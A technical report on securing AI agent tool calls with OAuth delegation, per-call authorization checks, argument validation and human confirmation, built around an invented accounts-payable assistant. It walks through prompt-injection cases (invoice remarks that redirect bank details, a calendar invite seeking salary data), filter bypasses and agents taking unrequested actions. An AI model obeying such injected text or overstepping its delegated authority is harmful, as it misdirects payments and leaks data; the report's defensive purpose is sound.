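# Applying API security practice to AI agent tool calls: user identity, equal authorization checks and confirmation of sensitive actions

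## What a tool call is, and which API security rules apply to it

An AI agent is a language model and the program that lets it choose and make tool calls to pursue a goal. In a tool call, the model writes a structured request to run a named operation with given arguments, such as looking up a record, sending a message or making a payment. Most of these operations are part of software that is older than the agent. Other programs use that software through its application programming interface (API), the set of requests it accepts over a network. When an agent pays an invoice, the accounting system usually receives the same kind of request as when an employee presses a button on a web page.

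Because the API request is the same whether an agent or a person sends it, much of what developers know about protecting APIs also applies to agents. The request should carry the identity of the person whose instruction started the work. The API should apply the same checks as if that person had sent the request directly, and a person should confirm sensitive actions before they take effect. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) reviewed 89 sources and concede that none of the underlying principles is new. But they found few documented deployments in which a person can reliably trace every consequential action to a human, keep it within what that human delegated, and contest it afterwards.

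### The path of a tool call

The rest of this report uses an invented example. Maya works in accounts payable. She is allowed to read invoices for the North region and pay invoices of up to 5,000 euros, but she is not allowed to change suppliers' bank details. She uses an AI agent that has four tools: `list_invoices`, `get_invoice`, `pay_invoice` and `update_bank_details`. The agent has `update_bank_details` because the whole department uses it, and some of Maya's colleagues maintain supplier records.

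Maya is the initiating user, the person whose request starts the work. She types, "Check invoice N-1042 and pay it if it is correct." The first tool call then takes this route:

1. The host, which is the program that runs the model, sends the model Maya's sentence along with a description of each tool: its name, its purpose and the arguments it takes.
2. The model writes a call in an agreed format, for instance `{"tool": "get_invoice", "arguments": {"invoice_id": "N-1042"}}`. This is still only text, and nothing has happened outside the model.
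3. The host either refuses the proposed call or executes it by passing it to a tool server, the program that turns tool calls into API requests or other operations.
4. The tool server sends the API an ordinary request, here `GET /invoices/N-1042`, and attaches a credential.
5. The API checks the request and returns the invoice. The tool server passes the result to the host, which adds it to the text that the model reads before it writes its next call or its answer.

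Many hosts and tool servers communicate through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard. Surapani and colleagues cite a study of public MCP repositories that counted 177,436 tools from November 2024 to February 2026, with a growing share that take actions rather than only read data.

In a conventional application, the program that picks the operation commonly holds the credential too. Surapani and colleagues point out that in an agent's tool call, the user who asked, the model that picked the operation, the program that holds the credential and the service that receives the request can all be separate parties. The host, the tool server and the API can each refuse a call, and a builder has to choose which of them performs each check.

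### Tokens, scopes and audience

Authentication establishes who is calling, and authorization determines whether that caller may perform the requested action. An agent may present a valid credential and still lack the authority to make a particular payment.

The usual credential is an access token, a piece of data from which the API can establish who is calling, for whom, and with what permissions. OAuth is the most common standard for issuing such tokens. Under its best-known procedure, the user signs in at an authorization server and agrees to the access that a program requests, and the server then issues a token to that program. The program attaches the token to each request, and the API verifies that the token comes from a server it trusts and has not expired. A token for Maya's assistant might contain the following:

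- user: Maya
- acting program: the invoice assistant
- scopes: `invoices:read`, `payments:create`
- audience: the invoice API
- expiry: one hour after issue

A scope is a named permission attached to the token, and it should only narrow what Maya can do herself. Scopes are also coarse. `payments:create` doesn't specify which invoices or how much money, so the API's own authorization rules have to enforce the North-region rule and the 5,000-euro limit. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes the same limit in the emerging standards. The MCP authorization specification, which builds on OAuth 2.1, and the Agent-to-Agent protocol, which connects agents to one another, cover endpoint authentication and coarse scopes. Mechanisms that tie authority to a single operation come mostly from research systems.

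A token's audience is the one service that should accept it. If the payroll system also accepted tokens meant for the invoice API, anyone who got hold of Maya's invoice token could read salaries with it. So a tool server that must call a second service on her behalf needs a second token, which it can get through token exchange.

### Least privilege, complete mediation and the confused deputy

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out two of the rules that apply to tool calls in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Least privilege means that every program and user should have only the permissions the job requires. Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object against the current permissions. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of designs that save time by reusing the result of an earlier check, since the permission may have changed since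 then. An agent that checks Maya's permissions only at login and then works for three hours is reusing an earlier result in this way.

The third idea is the confused deputy, a program tricked into using its own authority for someone who lacks it. Norm Hardy described it in 1988, in *The Confused Deputy*, with a story about a compiler on a commercial time-sharing system. The compiler could write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. The same directory held the billing file. Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one user entered the name of the billing file. That user had no permission to write to it, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records. The access check worked as designed, but it used the compiler's permissions when it should have used the user's.

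A tool server can easily end up in the same position as the compiler. Suppose the company connects the assistant to the invoice API through a single service account that can read every region and edit every supplier. Maya asks for a South-region invoice, the tool server requests it under the service account, and the API returns it without anyone having attacked the system. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* gives a similar example, in which a tool that should read one user's documents connects through a privileged account with access to everyone's. It is an entry in a list of risks for language-model applications from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit foundation.

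Surapani and colleagues frame the resulting test in terms of a user, an agent and a tool. The test is whether the right person has authorized this specific action, within the intended scope and in the current context. The agent's credential does little to establish this. Surapani and colleagues propose making the decision afresh at each tool call, which is the older security principle of complete mediation.

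### A caller that chooses its operations as it goes

The web page Maya used before she had an assistant sends only the requests its developers wrote. Zhou and Zhang contrast this with an agent, which assembles its sequence of operations at run time from text that mixes instructions with outside data.

As a result, nobody knows in advance which permissions a task will need. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who asks an assistant for a report based on approved records. The assistant can process the records locally or send them to a hosted service. Both methods produce the report, but sending the records discloses them to another party, and permission to read a document doesn't necessarily include permission to send it elsewhere. A finished report therefore doesn't show that the agent stayed within its authority.

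The other consequence is that text the model reads can steer it. Prompt injection is text in data the agent reads that the model follows as an instruction. For example, the remarks field of Maya's invoice N-1042 contains a notice that the supplier has changed banks and that whoever processes the invoice must first replace the account number on file with a new one, which belongs to a fraudster. The model receives the remarks, amount and due date from `get_invoice` as one stretch of text, and writes a call to `update_bank_details`.

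The API accepts that call under the shared service account, and the next payment goes to the fraudster. If the call ran under Maya's own identity, the API would refuse it, because she isn't allowed to change bank details. This is why Surapani and colleagues treat prompt injection as a way around authorization, and not only as a flaw in the model. They class it as a variant of the confused deputy, in which untrusted content uses the user's authority. This view is useful because builders can fix authorization even while models remain open to manipulation.

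But checking Maya's rights has limits. If the remarks had asked for immediate payment of a second, bogus invoice for 4,900 euros in the North region, every check would have passed, because she is entitled to make that payment even though she never asked for it. The host can't solve the problem by discarding the contents of invoices, because the assistant needs the amount and the due date to do its work. I think Zhou and Zhang are right to distinguish information that may influence a decision from a source that is entitled to authorize one.

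It is unclear how often such attacks succeed outside the laboratory. OWASP published a new edition of its list for language-model applications in August 2026, and practitioners ranked prompt injection first for the third time running, although Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports relatively few recorded incidents. Its rank therefore reflects expert judgment more than a count of cases. Excessive agency, OWASP's term for giving a model more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task needs, now ranks third. In OWASP (2026), the announcement of the new edition, Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity says that expert judgment and the incident record agree most clearly on this risk. He has a commercial interest in emphasizing it, since Zenity sells protection for agents.

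### The OWASP API list, applied to tool calls

OWASP also keeps a separate list for APIs. It drew up the first edition in 2019, according to ISACA's *Reviewing the 2023 OWASP API Top 10*, and the latest in 2023, according to Cloudflare's *What is the OWASP API Security Top 10?*. The list predates the spread of agents, but nine of its ten entries have a recognizable counterpart in tool calls. The tenth, security misconfiguration (API8), applies to a tool server as it does to any other server.

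| OWASP entry (2023) | Failure in an ordinary API | Counterpart in tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| API1: Broken object level authorization | The API checks that the caller may use the operation, but not that the caller may access this object | `get_invoice` returns a South-region invoice because the model supplied its number |
| API2: Broken authentication | An attacker can steal or forge a credential and pose as someone else | The tool server accepts calls without a token, or with a token for another audience |
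| API3: Broken object property level authorization | A caller who may see part of a record can read or change all of it | `get_invoice` gives the model internal fields that Maya's own screen leaves out |
| API4: Unrestricted resource consumption | The API sets no limit on the volume or cost of requests | The agent falls into a loop and calls `list_invoices` thousands of times |
| API5: Broken function level authorization | An ordinary user can run an administrator's operation | `update_bank_details` succeeds for Maya |
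| API6: Unrestricted access to sensitive business flows | A program can repeat a legitimate transaction at a harmful scale | The agent makes dozens of payments, each below 5,000 euros |
| API7: Server side request forgery | The API fetches any address that a caller supplies, including internal ones | A tool that opens links follows one from an invoice into the company network |
| API9: Improper inventory management | Old or undocumented versions of an API remain reachable | A tool from an abandoned trial remains available to the agent |
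| API10: Unsafe consumption of APIs | A program trusts data from another service without checking it | The model treats the remarks on an invoice as an instruction |

The entries on objects and functions are easy to confuse, but Maya's permissions show the difference. She may call `get_invoice`, so if the API checks only the function, she can read invoices from any region. Palo Alto Networks traces broken object level authorization to this gap. She may not change any supplier's bank details, so a function check is enough to block her calls to `update_bank_details`. To enforce the 5,000-euro limit, the API also has to check the amount.

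Some standard remedies need care when a model writes the arguments. *API 01:2023 — Broken object level authorization* advises developers to take identifiers from the user's session where they can, instead of trusting those the client sends. For Maya's assistant, her region should therefore come from her authenticated identity and never from an argument such as `"region": "North"`, which injected text could change. The same page recommends random identifiers an attacker cannot guess. These help less against an agent, since earlier tool results may have included real ones.

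*API 05:2023 — Broken function level authorization* describes APIs that rely on the client to call only the operations appropriate for its user. An agent has the same flaw if its system prompt (the builder's standing instructions to the model) forbids changes to bank details but the API it calls would accept them.

### How current guidance combines the three practices

Cloud providers and security bodies now give much the same advice. *AGENTSEC02-BP01 Implement tool authorization*, part of Amazon Web Services (AWS) guidance on agents, recommends authorization outside the model, user identity that travels with the tool call, and human review of operations that change something. It treats prompt instructions as an insufficient control because an attacker can manipulate them. The authorization check should be deterministic, meaning that the same request under the same conditions always gets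 the same answer, and it should run before the tool does, however the agent arrived at the call. One mistake AWS lists is failing to pass on the user's identity, so that every call runs with the agent's permissions.

AWS's gateway, a tool server that sits in front of other APIs, can evaluate rules about the user's role and the arguments of a call. For the gateway's own calls to an ordinary web API, the same AWS page lists two kinds of credential: an API key or a token under OAuth's client credentials grant. Both identify a program, so unless the gateway also conveys Maya's identity in some other way, the invoice API cannot check her rights, and the gateway's rules must be correct because they are the only check on those rights.

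OWASP's 2025 entry starts from what can go wrong and reaches similar advice. It recommends that tools act in the context of the specific user with the minimum privileges, that downstream systems perform the authorization, and that a human approve high-impact actions. Its example is an assistant that summarizes email. The developer chose a mail tool that can also send messages, and an attacker sends an email with instructions for the model to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it. A tool that can only read mail, a token with a read-only scope, or a rule that the user presses "send" on every draft would each have prevented this. OWASP lists rate limits and monitoring separately, as measures that reduce the damage but don't prevent it.

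Android Developers' *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities*, Google's guidance for app makers, likewise recommends giving every backend service its own authentication, authorization and input validation. Y-Security's *AI Agent Security Cheat Sheet*, a copy of OWASP's document of that name, lists overly permissive tools and high-impact actions without human oversight as risks. These documents agree, but they all offer advice, and none reports a measurement of how much harm the practices prevent.

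Much of excessive agency is an old weakness. MITRE's public catalog of software weaknesses lists the term under its entry for programs that run with more privilege than they need. The entry mentions excessive functionality and excessive permissions but not excessive autonomy. That omission is reasonable, because a person who clicks "pay" in a conventional application has already decided to make that payment. Maya decided only on a goal, and her assistant chose the calls. Confirmation restores the missing decision by requiring a person to allow one specified action, and recording that decision, before the host or another program executes the action.

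A person asked to approve an action can still decide badly. Auth0's *How to fix five critical AI agent security risks* describes an OWASP scenario in which a finance assistant reads a poisoned invoice and recommends an urgent payment to the attacker's account. The manager trusts the assistant's explanation and approves the payment without looking further.

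## Decide what to trust and where to check

The manager in the poisoned-invoice scenario accepted the assistant's explanation as if a colleague had checked the invoice. A tool server can fail in the same way if it accepts an account number because a known host sent it, even though the host got the number from the model, which got it from the remarks on an invoice. Builders can avoid this by dividing the system into trust zones, parts whose output the other parts must check before acting on it.

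### Drawing the zones

Surapani and colleagues first define who holds authority. Their principal hierarchy has five layers: the user, the organization that runs the agent, the main agent, any sub-agents, and the tool endpoints, such as APIs and databases. In the example, the layers are Maya, her company, the assistant, and the invoice API, with no sub-agents. Authority passes down the layers and should never increase as it does. The company can forbid something Maya asks for, and it can install a tool that she has no right to use, as it did with `update_bank_details`.

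Surapani and colleagues keep a graph of where information comes from and where it can go, separate from the hierarchy. The invoice system sits at the bottom of the hierarchy and carries out requests, but in the graph it is also a source of text, some of it written by suppliers. Suppliers have no authority over Maya's assistant, yet their words reach the model. A check on a tool call therefore has to establish both whether the available authority covers the action and whether the content that led to the call is allowed to cause that kind of action.

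| Part | What the others may accept from it | What they must check |
|---|---|---|
| User | Maya's goal and her decisions, once she has signed in | Whether her rights cover each action |
| Host | That it is the registered host, once it has authenticated | The user's identity, which must come from a token, and every argument, because the model wrote it |
| Model | Nothing that leads to an action | Tool names, arguments, and any statement about what Maya wants or has approved |
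| Tool server | Data of known origin, if the company runs or has reviewed the server | The format of its results and its claims about its own tools |
| API | Refusals, and fields that only the company can edit | Text and figures that outsiders supplied |
| Tool descriptions | Those the company has reviewed, as long as they stay the same | New or changed descriptions |
| Tool results | Facts for the task, within the limits of their source | Instructions, links and identifiers in them |

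All four of Maya's tools carry text from the model through the host and the tool server to the API. `list_invoices` and `get_invoice` change nothing in the accounting system, but they bring supplier text back to the model. The attack on invoice N-1042 entered through `get_invoice`, which a builder will rate as harmless if they sort tools only by whether they change data. `pay_invoice` reaches one zone further, to the bank, and the company may not be able to recover the money. `update_bank_details` stays inside the accounting system, but it can turn a supplier's text into a record that later payments rely on.

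### Why model output is untrusted input

It may seem odd to distrust the model when Maya is honest, her company wrote the host and a reputable vendor made the model. API developers already know a similar case. They write the company's web page themselves, but their API still checks every request from it, because the page runs on a computer where someone else can alter the request. With an agent, outsiders gain influence by another route:

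1. The model composes each call from everything in its context, which includes Maya's sentence, the builder's instructions, the tool descriptions and earlier results.
2. Outsiders wrote some of that text. Any supplier who can send an invoice can add a sentence to it.
3. The model cannot reliably separate instructions from data. Training reduces how often it follows the wrong text, but doesn't rule it out.
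4. An outsider may therefore have determined any argument in any call, and the call looks the same as one that Maya wanted.
5. The host's credential shows which program sent the call. It doesn't show whose text determined the arguments.

Trusting Maya, the host or the vendor doesn't break this chain, because none of them wrote the invoice. *MCP Security Considerations* (Syed, 2026), an individual Internet-Draft and not a standard, describes two assumptions that hide the problem. The tool server relies on an authorized host to have vetted the arguments, and the host relies on the server to limit what its tools can do. Syed writes that both assumptions often fail in practice, and would require servers to treat all arguments as untrusted.

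Surapani and colleagues argue that a failure rate of a few percent may be tolerable for text quality but not for irreversible actions, because an attacker can try again. If a manipulated invoice succeeds 2 percent of the time and each attempt is independent, an attacker who sends 100 invoices has an 87 percent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰).

Models also overstep without an attacker. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reviews 39 papers and reports that agents took harmless but unrequested actions at rates of up to 17.1 percent under realistic prompting. An assistant with four tools has fewer ways to overstep than a coding agent, but Maya's assistant could still pay invoice N-1043 along with N-1042 because both are due on Friday. Rashidi found that none of the access-control papers reviewed addressed this kind of error.

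Better models help, and Surapani and colleagues treat training as a first filter that reduces the number of bad calls. But they place the decision about authority outside the model, because training optimizes for a measured objective that only approximates what the model's designers want.

### Five places for the check

A builder can put the check in the system prompt, the host, a gateway shared by many agents, the tool server or the API.

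| Place | Information available there | What gets around it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The conversation, proposed arguments, and what the builder writes about the user | Text that persuades the model, or an ordinary model error | Very little, but it leaves no record of a decision |
| Host | User, arguments, conversation and earlier calls; the object only if the host looks it up | Calls that don't pass through the host; flaws in the host | Little delay, but each host needs its own rules |
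| Gateway | Arguments and the contents of the token; the object only by lookup; the conversation only if the host forwards it | Local tool servers and direct requests to the API | An extra network step and a system whose failure stops every agent |
| Tool server | Arguments, the contents of the token, and the object once the server has fetched it; no conversation by default | Other tool servers and direct requests to the API | Little delay, but each tool needs its own code |
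| API | Arguments, the object and its current state; the user only if the credential names her; no conversation by default | Errors in the API's rules; a shared account that hides the user | Low to moderate delay, and changes to software that another team may own |

Surapani and colleagues distinguish six places to put checks. They divide the host's checks in two, treat the gateway and the tool server largely as one, and add the sandbox, an operating-system boundary that limits access to files, processes and the network. They find that as checks move from the model toward the resource, they become harder to get around but have less information about the task and the reason for the call.

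They don't count the system prompt as an enforcement point. The model may not follow the prompt, nobody can verify the model's behavior against every possible input, and the prompt leaves no evidence that anyone applied a rule. Telling the model about Maya's payment limit is still useful because it will then propose fewer calls that are bound to fail.

The host is the best place to compare a call with the user's request. Rashidi cites a test of the Open Agent Passport, which applies fixed rules before each tool call. Under a strict policy, attackers' success rate fell from 74.6 percent to zero. This result assumes that nobody has compromised the enforcement software. Readers also need to know how many legitimate calls the policy refused because, as Surapani and colleagues note, a system that refuses everything also scores perfectly against attacks.

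An API should not rely on the host to have refused bad calls, because hosts have flaws of their own. Rashidi confirmed in the US national vulnerability database that earlier versions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, could run code from an untrusted project before the user had agreed to trust it. Anthropic has fixed this flaw. At the Pwn2Own hacking contest in Berlin in 2026, contestants demonstrated vulnerabilities in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor.

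The delays in the table are estimates. Surapani and colleagues rate them only as low or moderate, but they expect a full assessment of a call's task and the origin of its arguments to take tens to hundreds of milliseconds. At 100 milliseconds per call, this would add ten seconds to a session with 100 calls, which is a reason to use simple rules for routine reads and keep the full assessment for payments.

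### One denied call, checked in different places

Surapani and colleagues work through a hypothetical attack to show how the outcome depends on the enforcement point, the place in the software that allows or refuses a call. In their example, a user asks a calendar assistant to summarize the week's meetings, and one invitation contains a request to send the user's salary information to an outside email address.

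1. The system grants the agent authority to read that week's calendar, and nothing else.
2. The agent calls the calendar tool, and the enforcement point allows it.
3. The invitations come back, and the system labels their text as untrusted.
4. The model proposes a salary lookup in the personnel system. The enforcement point refuses, because the lookup lies outside the grant and its arguments come from untrusted text.
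5. The model proposes an email to the outside address. The enforcement point refuses again, because the user never delegated the right to send anything and untrusted text may not trigger a privileged action.
6. The enforcement point records the decision, the rule that matched and the sources that influenced the call.
7. The user reviews the refusal and can confirm it, allow the action once or narrow the grant.

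Nobody had to recognize the invitation as an attack, so the outcome would have been the same if a filter had missed the sentence. The outcome in the trace does depend on a precise grant and on labels that stay attached to information as the model reworks it. Surapani and colleagues list tracking these labels through summaries as an open research problem.

They then consider how other enforcement points would handle the email in step 5. A guard next to the model has the tool name and the recipient and can block the call. But it cannot connect the email with the invitation unless another component passes on the labels, and a sub-agent that calls the mail tool by another path bypasses it. A check in the tool's own code can restrict mail to internal recipients, but it cannot distinguish this message from an outside email the user asked for. A gateway at the mail service receives a valid token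 and an outside address. Without information about the user's delegation, it must either refuse all outside mail or let this message through.

Refusing the email for the reasons given in step 5 requires a check in the host that has access to the labels. If a call bypasses the host, only a check at the mail service can guarantee a refusal.

Maya's assistant needs checks in both the host and the API because each can stop calls that the other can't. Her rights cover payment of the bogus 4,900-euro invoice, so the API would accept it. The host has the sentence where she named invoice N-1042, so it can refuse a call with any other invoice number. But if a script calls the API directly with the assistant's token to change bank details, the call bypasses the host, so the API has to refuse it.

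### Keep credentials out of the model's context

An enforcement point can check only the calls that pass through it. If the model's context contains an access token, an injected instruction can make the model write that token into an email, and the recipient can then call the API directly. Tokens therefore don't belong in prompts, tool results or error messages. A credential broker can hold them instead and attach the right one after the enforcement point allows a call.

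Zhou and Zhang describe two research systems of this type. MiniScope forwards an agent's requests during a session without giving the agent a reusable credential. In SUDP, the user approves a standardized description of an operation, and the credential custodian executes only a matching operation. Tying approval to one operation matters because a manipulated model that never obtains the token can still send a broker a request to pay a bogus invoice. With SUDP, approval to pay N-1042 wouldn't cover that request.

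### Validate the arguments

The tool server should compare the arguments of each call with a schema, a formal description of the values it accepts. A schema for `pay_invoice` could look like this:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "invoice_id": {"type": "string", "pattern": "^N-[0-9]{4}$"},
    "amount_eur": {"type": "number", "exclusiveMinimum": 0}
  },
  "required": ["invoice_id", "amount_eur"],
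  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The last line rejects any argument not defined in the schema, so the model cannot supply a user, a region or a bank account. But N-1042 and N-1043 both fit the schema, and only the API can compare the amount with the invoice.

A value of the right type can still contain code. If `list_invoices` accepts a supplier's name, the tool server must pass that name to the database as a separate parameter and never paste it into a query or a command. Lists of forbidden commands are a poor substitute for this. Rashidi describes ShellSieve, which uses a language model to propose ways around such lists and a sandbox to test them. Of 1,709 lists from GitHub, between 69.0 and 98.6 percent proved fragile, depending on the type of bypass. OWASP recommends replacing open-ended tools with narrow ones. For example, an agent that needs to save a file should get a tool that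 writes files rather than one that runs shell commands, which can do far more.

Some tool-call arguments refer to work in progress, such as a batch of payments that one call creates and the next extends. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has no sessions, so the model passes the batch's identifier from call to call. The MCP specification calls such an identifier "a name, not a capability". A caller may have guessed or stolen it, so the server has to verify on every call that the batch belongs to that caller.

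Addresses need the most care. If the company adds a tool that opens delivery notes linked from invoices, a supplier could link to an internal address and make the tool send a request there, an attack called server-side request forgery. Syed warns in particular about requests to the internal service that gives a cloud machine its credentials. The security firm Bishop Fox discusses disclosed flaws in mcp-atlassian, a tool server for Atlassian's products, that let an attacker go from such a request to running code remotely.

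The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* covers a related case, in which a malicious tool server gives the host internal addresses during sign-in. The same defenses suit a tool that opens links, which should require encrypted connections, block private and reserved address ranges, and repeat the check after every redirect. Developers shouldn't write the address check themselves, because attackers use unusual encodings that homemade parsers miss. A domain name can also point to a harmless address during the check and to an internal one a moment later, so the tool should connect to the address it checked.

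### Treat tool descriptions and results as data

The model reads a tool's description before it chooses a call, so whoever writes the description can influence that choice. For example, an outside supplier of a currency converter could write a description instructing the model to send the converter the full text of every invoice. Surapani and colleagues add that a description can omit side effects or become wrong when the tool's code changes. They recommend tying each approved description to the tool's version and to a hash (a short fingerprint of the text), and repeating the review when either changes.

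MCP also lets a server label its tools, for instance as read-only or destructive. The specification requires hosts to treat these labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Model Context Protocol (2026), a post on the labels by the protocol's maintainers, notes that a server can declare a tool read-only and then delete the user's files. It also acknowledges that most hosts trust a server simply because it has been installed. Tool names are no more reliable, since a second server could offer its own `pay_invoice`. The host should add its own identifier to each tool's name, because MCP doesn't guarantee that server names are unique.

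A schema for results lets the host reject an invoice whose amount field contains a sentence, but it can't catch an instruction in the remarks field, where any sentence is valid. The tool server can leave out the remarks when the task doesn't need them, and otherwise the host can mark them as text from an outside source. Marking lowers the chance that the model will follow an instruction in the remarks, but the next call still has to be checked as if the model had followed it.

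### Restrict outgoing connections

The maintainers' post repeats a warning by the programmer Simon Willison about what he calls the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An agent with all three can follow an attacker's instructions to leak data. Researchers demonstrated this with a malicious calendar entry, a calendar tool and a tool that runs code.

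Maya's assistant handles both private data and untrusted content. The company can block most routes for data to leave by letting the assistant's host and tool server connect only to the model, the invoice API and the sign-in service. An egress proxy, a program that forwards outgoing connections only to approved destinations, can enforce this even when a tool's own address check fails. But it can't stop data from leaving through a permitted operation. If `pay_invoice` accepted a free-text payment reference, an injected instruction could make the assistant put confidential figures in it, and the supplier would see them on a bank statement.

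### Central gateway or checks at the API

The reasons for using a gateway are mostly organizational, since one team can write and review the rules for every agent and keep the records in one place. A gateway can also protect an old or purchased API that the company cannot change. MCP makes the gateway's checks easier by letting a tool definition mark arguments for the host to copy into the request's headers, where the gateway can read them without parsing the body. The tool server must act on the same values the gateway checked, or the gateway could approve one payment while the server makes another.

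But a gateway often lacks the facts it needs. A call may contain the invoice number, N-1042, while the invoice's region is in the accounting system. The gateway must look up the region each time or keep a copy, which can go out of date. It also can't control calls that bypass it. A host with a token that the API accepts directly can skip the gateway's limits and monitoring. The Model Context Protocol security guidance gives this as one reason for banning tool servers from passing on a host's token unchanged.

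Checking at the API makes sense because every route to an invoice ends there, and the API has the current record and already applies the company's rules to people who use the web page. OWASP and Android Developers also favor checks there. But each API's team has to get its rules right, and the API has little information about the task and often receives a credential that identifies only the agent.

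Rules about users and objects therefore belong at the API, where a mistake in the host or the gateway can't give Maya more access than she is allowed. The gateway suits rules that no single API can apply, such as which agents may use which tools and how many calls an agent may make per hour. If an API can't distinguish between users, the gateway has to check their rights, and the company must configure its network so that only the gateway can connect to the API.

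Maya's company doesn't need that workaround because its invoice API already applies her limits when she signs in to the web page. The API can also apply them to the assistant's requests once those requests identify her instead of the shared service account.

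## Carry the user's identity to the API

Whether the invoice API can identify Maya depends on the credential the tool server attaches to its request. The tool server can use a shared service account, forward the token it received from the host, or obtain a new token. The assistant is impersonating Maya if the new token names only her, but if the token names both Maya and the assistant, she has delegated part of her authority to it.

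### Four ways to call an API for a user

| Method | Whom the API can identify | What the API can enforce | What its log shows | When the choice is defensible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared service account | The program | The program's permissions, which must cover everyone who uses it | The same account for every call | All users may see the same data, or no user started the work |
| Forwarding the user's token | Maya, and perhaps the host that obtained the token | Maya's rights and the token's scopes | Maya, with no trace of the tool server | The API's owner runs the forwarding program as part of the API; MCP never allows it |
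| Impersonation | Maya | Maya's rights and the new token's scopes | Maya, as if she had sent the request herself | The API cannot process a second identity, and another log records the agent |
| Delegation | Maya and the assistant | Maya's rights, the scopes, and separate limits for the assistant | Both | Wherever the sign-in service and the API support it |

Shared accounts are common. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites a survey in which 45.6 percent of organizations ran agents on shared API keys and only 21.9 percent treated agents as separate identities. A shared account suits a tool that looks up exchange rates, which everyone in the company may see, but it doesn't suit `get_invoice`, because a developer would have to write a region filter into the tool server to keep South-region invoices from Maya. One bug in that filter would expose every region. AWS's *Propagate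 user authorization context in AI agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes such filtering as a single point of failure.

Impersonation and delegation both let the API apply Maya's rights. *RFC 8693*, the OAuth standard for exchanging tokens, distinguishes them by whether the receiving service can tell the assistant apart from the user. The sign-in service can limit an impersonation token to a few scopes, a short period or a single use, but within those limits the API has to treat the assistant as Maya.

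Suppose the accounting system receives 40 payments in Maya's name within one minute. Under impersonation, the company cannot tell from the system's log whether she or the assistant made them, and it cannot block the assistant there without also locking her out. Under delegation, the API can refuse every request that names the assistant while Maya continues to work on the web page. It could also limit the assistant to 1,000 euros per payment and leave her own limit at 5,000. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, recommends replacing impersonation with delegation because nobody is clearly accountable when agents are indistinguishable from users.

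Delegation needs more support from other software, because the sign-in service must issue tokens that name the acting program and the API must read that name. Existing specifications don't define a consistent way to represent the acting program across token types, according to *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), an individual draft and not a standard. Under the draft, every token would separately identify which client registration obtained it, who authorized the action and which program is acting. Until APIs share such a format, a builder has to test whether a particular API uses the acting program's identity or ignores it.

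### Exchange Maya's token for one the API accepts

Maya signs in through the host and agrees that it may use the invoice tool server for her. The company's sign-in service, which is the authorization server in OAuth's terms, gives the host a token whose audience is the tool server. The invoice API would reject this token because it is meant for another service. So when a call to `pay_invoice` arrives, the tool server first verifies Maya's token and then asks the sign-in service to exchange it. The request has these parameters:

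| Parameter | Value | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| `grant_type` | `urn:ietf:params:oauth:grant-type:token-exchange` | Tells the sign-in service that this is a token exchange |
| `subject_token` | The token that the host sent | Identifies Maya |
| `subject_token_type` | `urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:access_token` | Gives the type of Maya's token |
| `actor_token` | The assistant's own token | Identifies the assistant |
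| `actor_token_type` | `urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:access_token` | Gives the type of the assistant's token |
| `audience` | `urn:example:invoice-api` | Names the service that will receive the new token |
| `scope` | `payments:create` | Lists the permissions the tool server wants |

The tool server also proves its own identity with a secret or a certificate. Jones and colleagues warn that if the sign-in service skipped this check, anyone who had stolen Maya's token could exchange it for tokens to other services. As a further safeguard, the sign-in service can check Maya's token for a `may_act` entry, which names the programs allowed to act for her.

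The standard makes `actor_token` optional, but without it the result can only be impersonation. Including it doesn't guarantee delegation either, because the sign-in service decides whether to issue a token that names both parties. A developer should therefore decode a token during testing and look at what it contains. For Maya's payment, the contents should look like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "urn:example:sign-in",
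  "sub": "maya",
  "act": {"sub": "invoice-assistant"},
  "aud": "urn:example:invoice-api",
  "scope": "payments:create",
  "nbf": 1791363600,
  "exp": 1791363900
}
```

`iss` is the issuer, the company's sign-in service. `sub` is the subject, the person whose rights apply, and `act` is the actor, the program using those rights. `aud` is the audience. The last two entries give the period of validity in seconds since the start of 1970, here from 9:00 to 9:05 UTC on October 7, 2026.

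Five minutes is long enough for a payment. Keeping the period short matters because the exchange creates no lasting link between the two tokens. If the company revokes Maya's original token at 9:01, the new one stays valid until 9:05 unless the company has built a separate way to revoke it.

In this example the tool server serves only the invoice assistant, so the company has registered both under one name. If several agents shared the server, the server would become the current actor, and the token would list the assistant inside `act` as an earlier actor. Jones and colleagues allow an API to log earlier actors but not to base access decisions on them.

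When the payment request arrives, the API makes its checks in this order:

1. It verifies the signature and the issuer. Until then, anyone could have written the other entries.
2. It compares the current time with `nbf` and `exp`.
3. It checks that `aud` names the invoice API.
4. It checks that `invoice-assistant` is a program that may act for users here.
5. It checks that `scope` covers the operation, here creating a payment.
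6. It looks up Maya's current permissions and applies them to invoice N-1042, as it would if she had pressed the button herself.

The API should return status code 401, for an invalid token, if the signature, dates or audience is wrong. If the token is valid but the actor, the scope or Maya's own rights don't cover the payment, it should return 403. The response should also show whether a scope is missing, because under MCP a host acting for a user should respond to a missing scope by requesting a token with more permissions. A new token wouldn't help if the invoice belongs to the South region, because no scope can give Maya access to it.

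### Audience binding

An access token usually works for anyone who holds it. *RFC 8707* (Campbell, Bradley and Tschofenig) limits the damage by adding a `resource` parameter to token requests. The host sets it to the token's intended destination, and the sign-in service records that destination in the token's audience. A service that receives the token in a legitimate request then can't use it elsewhere.

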